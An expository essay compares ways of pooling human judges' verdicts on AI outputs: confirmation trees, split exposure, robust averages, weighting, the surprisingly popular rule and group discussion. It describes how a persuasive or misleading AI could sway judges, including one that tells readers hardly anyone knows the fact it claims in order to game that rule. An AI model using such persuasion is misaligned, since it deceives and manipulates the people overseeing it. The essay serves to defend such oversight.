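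People can't copy an AI's answer if they record their own before seeing it. Usually, the AI recommends an answer and a person then accepts or rejects it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also works without AI advice, breaks the tie.

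The researchers simulated the tree on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos, news headlines and fake hotel reviews. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and the pooled estimate was 4.45 points. The difference came from the cases where the person and the AI disagreed:

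| How often the final answer was right after a disagreement | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| Second person breaks the tie | 71% | 47% |

People with advice mostly stuck to their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. Berger and colleagues describe this with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell good advice from bad (d′) from a general reluctance to take advice (c). If H is the rate at which people accept right advice they had disagreed with, F is the rate for wrong advice, and z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, then

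d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

With H at 34 percent and F at 20 percent, d′ is about 0.43 and c about 0.63. A d′ of zero would mean people couldn't tell good advice from bad, and a positive c means they lean toward rejecting advice. The AI was right in 77 percent of cases, so this reluctance did them more harm than good. The tree only needs a second person who is reasonably good at the question itself, and nobody has to evaluate advice.

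The tree does worst when the AI is wrong. In those cases it was 11.9 points less accurate than people with advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people with no AI. Judging by the averages for right and wrong AI answers, the tree beats people with advice only if the AI is right more than about 53 percent of the time. Someone could therefore make the tree do worse than people with advice by submitting only cases that the AI gets wrong.

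This happens because the AI holds one of three votes. If each person is right with probability 0.6, the tree is right 84 percent of the time when the AI is right, since it fails only if both people are wrong. When the AI is wrong, the tree is right only if both people are right, which happens 36 percent of the time. A majority of three people without the AI would be right 65 percent of the time, whether or not the AI is right.

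Most of the AI advisers in these datasets gave a label or a probability, and people rejected their wrong advice fairly often. A model that argues for its answer is harder to reject. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, a consultant arguing for the wrong answer cut accuracy from 61 to 37 percent. A confirmation tree that gave the same misleading AI a vote would also be right 37 percent of the time (0.61²). A majority of three people who voted before hearing the consultant, with no vote for the AI, would be right about 66 percent of the time. Early votes are therefore a good defense against a misleading model, provided the model has no vote. There is little reason to give it one when people are voting on its own answer.

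An independent AI that is usually right can still be a useful voter. An earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), found that the tree beat a three-person majority by up to 10 points on six datasets and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgments. This depends on people and the AI making different mistakes. The tree can't outperform both the AI alone and the human majority when people's decisions are highly correlated with the AI's and with each other's.

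The tree also takes more human effort than advice, because 22 to 49 percent of cases in the ten datasets needed a tiebreaker. Organizers can save their best judges for that role. For people in the weakest third, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points when a high performer broke the ties and by about 9 points when an average performer did.

Voting early doesn't help on questions that people can't answer unaided. Berger and colleagues also tested AI advice that came with explanations, and the tree lost in three of 16 comparisons. All three involved fake hotel reviews, which people could spot only 51 percent of the time on their own. Most readers would have had to guess the date of the Boston footage before looking anything up, so an early majority vote wouldn't have been worth protecting.

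### Showing the output to only some judges

With split exposure, the organizer randomly chooses some judges to see the AI's output and gives the others only the question. Suppose 100 people watch the Boston clip and say whether it comes from the October 2025 protest, and 60 correctly say yes. Another 100 watch the clip and read the false note, and only 35 say yes. With groups of this size, the margin of error for the difference is about 13 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points.

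The gap also roughly measures how persuasive the note was. For datasets with separate groups, Berger and colleagues divided the change in answers by the largest change possible. Here, 60 people in the first group disagreed with the note, so it changed the minds of about 42 percent (25 in 60) of the people who would otherwise have rejected it.

A large gap shows that the output influenced people, but it doesn't show whether they moved toward the truth. Suppose the clip had been from 2017 and the note had been correct. Then 60 people in the first group and 35 in the second would have been wrong, and the gap would still have been 25 points. The organizer can't just adopt the verdict of the people who didn't see the note. The sensible response to a large gap is to send the output to someone who can check it properly.

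A small gap doesn't guarantee accuracy either. An AI answer that repeats a misconception most people already hold will barely change the vote.

A third group could receive the sources without the AI's argument. In the Boston case, these people would have found nothing in the three links that dated the footage, so they would probably have voted much like the people who saw only the clip. If an output persuades people but its sources don't, the output may claim more than they support. But a good answer may also persuade people when its sources alone don't, because it connects facts they wouldn't have connected themselves or explains a technical source they would have misunderstood.

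Pooling the groups' votes would defeat the purpose of separating them. In the example, 95 of the 200 people answer correctly, so the combined majority is wrong even though half the crowd never saw the note. The comparison also fails if the unexposed judges find the same argument elsewhere, as they could have by asking Grok about the clip. The organizer must also control who sees the output, which is easier with invited raters than with volunteers who may have already read it.

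Experiments have made this basic comparison many times. Liu and colleagues' quiz compared people who worked alone with people whom an AI tried to persuade, and four of the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* compared separate groups with and without AI advice. But these studies measured AI's influence on questions whose answers the researchers knew, and didn't use the gap between the groups to decide which new outputs to check more closely. A trial of that use would have to report how often large gaps came from false outputs and how often they came from true ones that taught people something.

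Developers should be careful about using the gap in training, because a model penalized for every large gap would learn to avoid changing people's minds, even when those people are wrong.

### Medians and trimmed means

When judges give ratings, the organizer can limit the effect of extreme answers by using the median, which is the middle rating, or a trimmed mean. A 20 percent trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings and averages the rest.

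Suppose judges rate the probability that a false claim is true, and their ratings form a bell curve around 30 with a standard deviation of 10. A persuasive model then raises some judges' ratings by 40 points:

| Share of judges moved | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 20% | 38 | 33 | 34 |
| 60% | 54 | 60 | 56 |

When 20 percent of the judges are persuaded, the median and the trimmed mean stay much closer to the original rating than the ordinary mean does. When 60 percent are persuaded, the median ends up further from the truth than the ordinary mean, because the unpersuaded minority has little effect on it.

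Robust averages therefore help when only a few judges rely heavily on a chatbot. But Fortuna and Bertalanič showed that these averages can't remove an error that everyone shares. They therefore do little against an output that moves all the judges by similar amounts, and the persuasion experiments found something closer to this case.

Medians can also help when nobody is persuading anyone. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland. The country had 184 inhabitants per square kilometer. The median estimate was 130, but a few enormous guesses raised the mean to 2,644. The median was still too low on all six questions. For the number of assaults in 2006, it was 4,000, while the true figure was 9,272. Taking the median removed the effect of the wild guesses but not the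 crowd's tendency to guess low. On a scale from 0 to 100, wild guesses can't distort the mean as much, so using the median helps less.

### Giving some judges more weight

More accurate judges' votes should carry more weight. If a judge is right with probability p, their independent vote multiplies the odds on the answer they choose by p/(1 − p), which is 4 for a judge who is right 80 percent of the time and 1.5 for one who is right 60 percent of the time. One 80 percent judge should therefore outvote three 60 percent judges, whose combined factor is about 3.4, but not four, whose combined factor is about 5.1.

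To set such weights, the organizer has to test people on items with known answers, and short tests are unreliable. On a 20-item test, about one in twenty judges whose real accuracy is 60 percent would score 80 percent or more by luck. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger and colleagues note that unweighted majority voting is surprisingly hard to beat consistently, partly because it doesn't rely on weights that could be wrong.

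The choice of test items matters even more, because a judge who is good at spotting clumsy errors may be as easy to persuade as anyone else. A test of resistance to persuasion has to include false answers that the current model has argued well. It also needs well-argued true answers, because otherwise someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

When no past results exist, organizers sometimes give more weight to people who tend to agree with others. This works if people are right more often than not, since accurate judges will often agree on the correct answer. But when the same persuasive output has misled many of them, this method penalizes the people who spotted the mistake, as Community Notes' filter for unreliable raters does.

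Weighting votes by confidence is also risky, because persuasion can raise confidence without improving accuracy. The consultant in the experiment by Carro and colleagues did this, raising average confidence from 57 to 73. Suppose 55 of 100 judges reject a falsehood with a confidence of 57, and the other 45 accept it with a confidence of 73. The falsehood loses the ordinary vote but wins the weighted one by 3,285 points to 3,135. Using the confidence that people reported before they saw the AI's output would avoid this particular problem.

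Weighting votes by confidence adds little even when no one is trying to persuade the voters. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, had people predict football games, basketball games and the 2018 US midterm elections. Compared with a simple majority, weighting by confidence changed the crowd's accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.7 percentage points. People who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics were individually better at predicting elections than the full sample (68.2 versus 60.8 percent), but their majority vote was slightly less accurate (77.3 versus 79.1 percent). That difference is two races out of 110 and may well be luck, but choosing the more knowledgeable individuals didn't produce a better crowd. There were only 32 of them, and they may have made similar mistakes.

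### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

A minority sometimes knows that it is a minority, and this can reveal that the majority is wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) illustrates this with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is the state's best-known city. The capital is Harrisburg, and people who know this also expect most others to get it wrong.

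Under the "surprisingly popular" rule, each judge answers the question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The rule then picks the answer that gets a larger share of votes than the judges predicted. For example, when judges are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, those who wrongly answer "yes" expect almost everyone to agree, and those who answer "no" also expect many others to say "yes". The average prediction for "yes" is therefore higher than the actual share of "yes" votes, so the rule chooses "no".

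The reasoning behind the rule compares two hypothetical worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90 percent of people would say "yes", and if it weren't, 60 percent would. People know these percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict a "yes" share between 60 and 90 percent. The correct answer is "no", so the actual share is 60 percent, which is below the average prediction.

Prelec and colleagues also prove that votes and confidence alone can't always identify the right answer. In their example, two-thirds of people vote "yes" on each of two questions, with the same levels of confidence, but the correct answer is "no" to one and "yes" to the other. The responses to the two questions differ only in people's predictions of how others will vote.

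On 490 items, the rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. For state capitals it made 48 percent fewer. It also helped art professionals recognize expensive works. The average professional had a 30 percent chance of valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of professionals did so only 10 percent of the time. Each professional leaned toward a low price because they knew that expensive works are rare, and voting counted that shared knowledge once per person. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from half to about a quarter.

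Now suppose a model persuades 60 percent of the judges to accept a falsehood, and the other 40 percent reject it. The result depends on what people predict:

| Average prediction for the falsehood | Actual support | Answer the rule picks |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | The truth |
| 50% | 60% | The falsehood |

The average prediction could be 70 percent if the persuaded judges expect 80 percent of people to agree with them and the others, having noticed how convincing the argument is, expect 55 percent to fall for it. If both groups guessed an even split, the average would be 50 percent.

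A persuasive model could try to bring about the second case by telling each reader that hardly anyone knows the fact it is about to reveal. Readers who believed it would vote for the falsehood and predict that few others would. The falsehood would then look like expert knowledge, and the rule would favor it more strongly than a majority vote does. Many conspiracy theories already include the claim that most people don't see the truth.

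This attack breaks an assumption of the theory. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) states as a theorem that the average prediction lies between the shares of votes expected in the two possible worlds. The theorem holds only if people have a sound idea of how others would vote in each world, and few people have any idea how a new AI argument will affect a crowd. Prelec and colleagues warn that the answer that best fits the available evidence may be wrong if that evidence is misleading. They also suggest rewarding people for honest and accurate predictions, which discourages deliberate manipulation but can't correct a sincere prediction that a model has distorted.

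Lay crowds may get less from the rule than experts do. Prelec and colleagues' general-knowledge study, the only one with participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, had 14 percent fewer errors than majority voting. On 81 percent of its questions, the average prediction was between 40 and 60 percent, which left the rule little room to overturn a majority. Rutchick and colleagues' results point the same way:

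| Predictions | Majority right | Surprisingly popular answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Football, all participants | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football, top scorers on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Elections, top scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

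The gains among people with tested knowledge are consistent but small, at two to seven games or races in each study. Nobody can know the result of a future game, so predicting games is a harder test of the rule than answering questions about state capitals. Judging a false AI answer lies somewhere in between, since a few judges may know the truth but may not know how many others do.

*Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) puts people's predictions about each other to another use, combining probability forecasts when nobody's past accuracy is known. The method did significantly better than existing ones on 500 two-choice problems. It too needs judges who have some sense of what others believe.

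### Letting the judges talk to each other

Organizers often keep judges apart so that one person's mistake can't spread. The classic evidence for this practice is an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, in which groups of 12 students answered each question five times. Between rounds, some saw the group's average estimate, some saw everyone's estimates and some saw nothing. Students who saw other people's answers gave increasingly similar estimates and became more confident, but the group's estimate did not become significantly more accurate.

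An identity quoted in the paper clarifies what happened. For squared errors,

error of the group's average = average individual error − diversity,

where diversity is the variance of the estimates. Suppose the truth is 20 and two people guess 10 and 50. Their average is 30, so its squared error is 100, while their individual errors average 500. If they then move to 25 and 35, their individual errors average only 125, but the average is still 30 and its error still 100. People can therefore become much more accurate individually without making the crowd any wiser.

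Other experiments found benefits from exchange. Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, put people in groups of only Democrats or only Republicans and asked them politically charged factual questions, for example about changes in unemployment under President Obama. Participants could revise their answers after seeing answers from others in their group. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, individual beliefs became 35 percent more accurate, and the two parties moved closer together without any contact between them. Some of the 35 percent could come from convergence alone, as the identity shows, so it can't be read as the improvement in the crowd's average. But if each group had merely settled on its own partisan answers, the two parties would not have moved closer together.

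In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a live event general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The participants then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on an answer. The average of four groups' answers had 49 percent less error than the average of 1,400 people's original estimates.

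Discussion made answers within a group more alike but made the groups' answers differ more from one another. The groups' answers were less biased than the averages of their members' first guesses, and averaging across groups canceled some of the remaining error. For the same reason, five people from five different groups gave a better average than five people from one group. A second attempt without discussion reduced the crowd's error by less than 3 percent, so extra time to think doesn't explain the improvement.

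Two differences help explain why discussion worked here and seeing others' numbers didn't in Zurich. The first is that people could give reasons. Navajas and colleagues found that the groups' answers were more accurate than those produced by any of seven simple formulas, including the median and a confidence-weighted average. In a laboratory version, members of 20 further groups said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their decisions. A person who knows that a building has 80 floors can offer a fact that improves everyone's estimate, whereas people who see only a number on a screen can't tell whether it reflects knowledge or a guess.

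The small groups also never heard from each other, so a mistake in one couldn't spread to the rest. In Zurich, by contrast, all 12 members of a group saw the same information from the same people.

Whether social influence helps a group also depends on its members' initial estimates. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people, including the one in Zurich. When most first guesses were low and a few were enormous, groups gained more from discussions in which some people had extra influence, because this kept the enormous guesses from dominating the average. When the guesses formed a bell curve, equal influence worked better. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, had reached a similar conclusion with a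 mathematical model in which the crowd's initial accuracy and diversity determine whether influence helps.

It also matters who has influence. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) shows mathematically that exchange tends to help when the more accurate people are better connected and harder to sway. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* applies this idea in a method that gives special attention to people who resist changing their answers. A persuasive AI could undermine both conditions. If it makes the people it misleads more confident, they may resist correction and persuade everyone else.

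Most of these studies concern numbers, and Lorenz and colleagues deliberately excluded persuasion. *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity* is a closer parallel to checking AI outputs. In that study, people exchanged judgments about whether news was true, and they improved more often when they saw each other's probabilities than when they saw only yes-or-no verdicts. People can tell from a probability of 55 percent that someone is nearly undecided, which they can't tell from a "yes".

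If a false AI answer persuades 60 percent of judges, 68 percent of random groups of five would start with a majority for the falsehood, but 92 percent would include at least one person who rejects it. Discussion lets that person explain what is wrong, which an ordinary vote does not. This helps most when the mistake is easy to demonstrate, such as a linked page that doesn't contain the claimed date. If the dissenter has only a vague suspicion, the group may talk them out of it. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, small-group discussion after an AI debate raised confidence without raising accuracy.

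An organizer can get some of the benefit of discussion and still keep the independent votes by following the sequence Navajas and colleagues used. People answer privately, discuss the question in separate small groups, and then answer privately again. The organizer then has both sets of votes and a record of which groups changed their minds.
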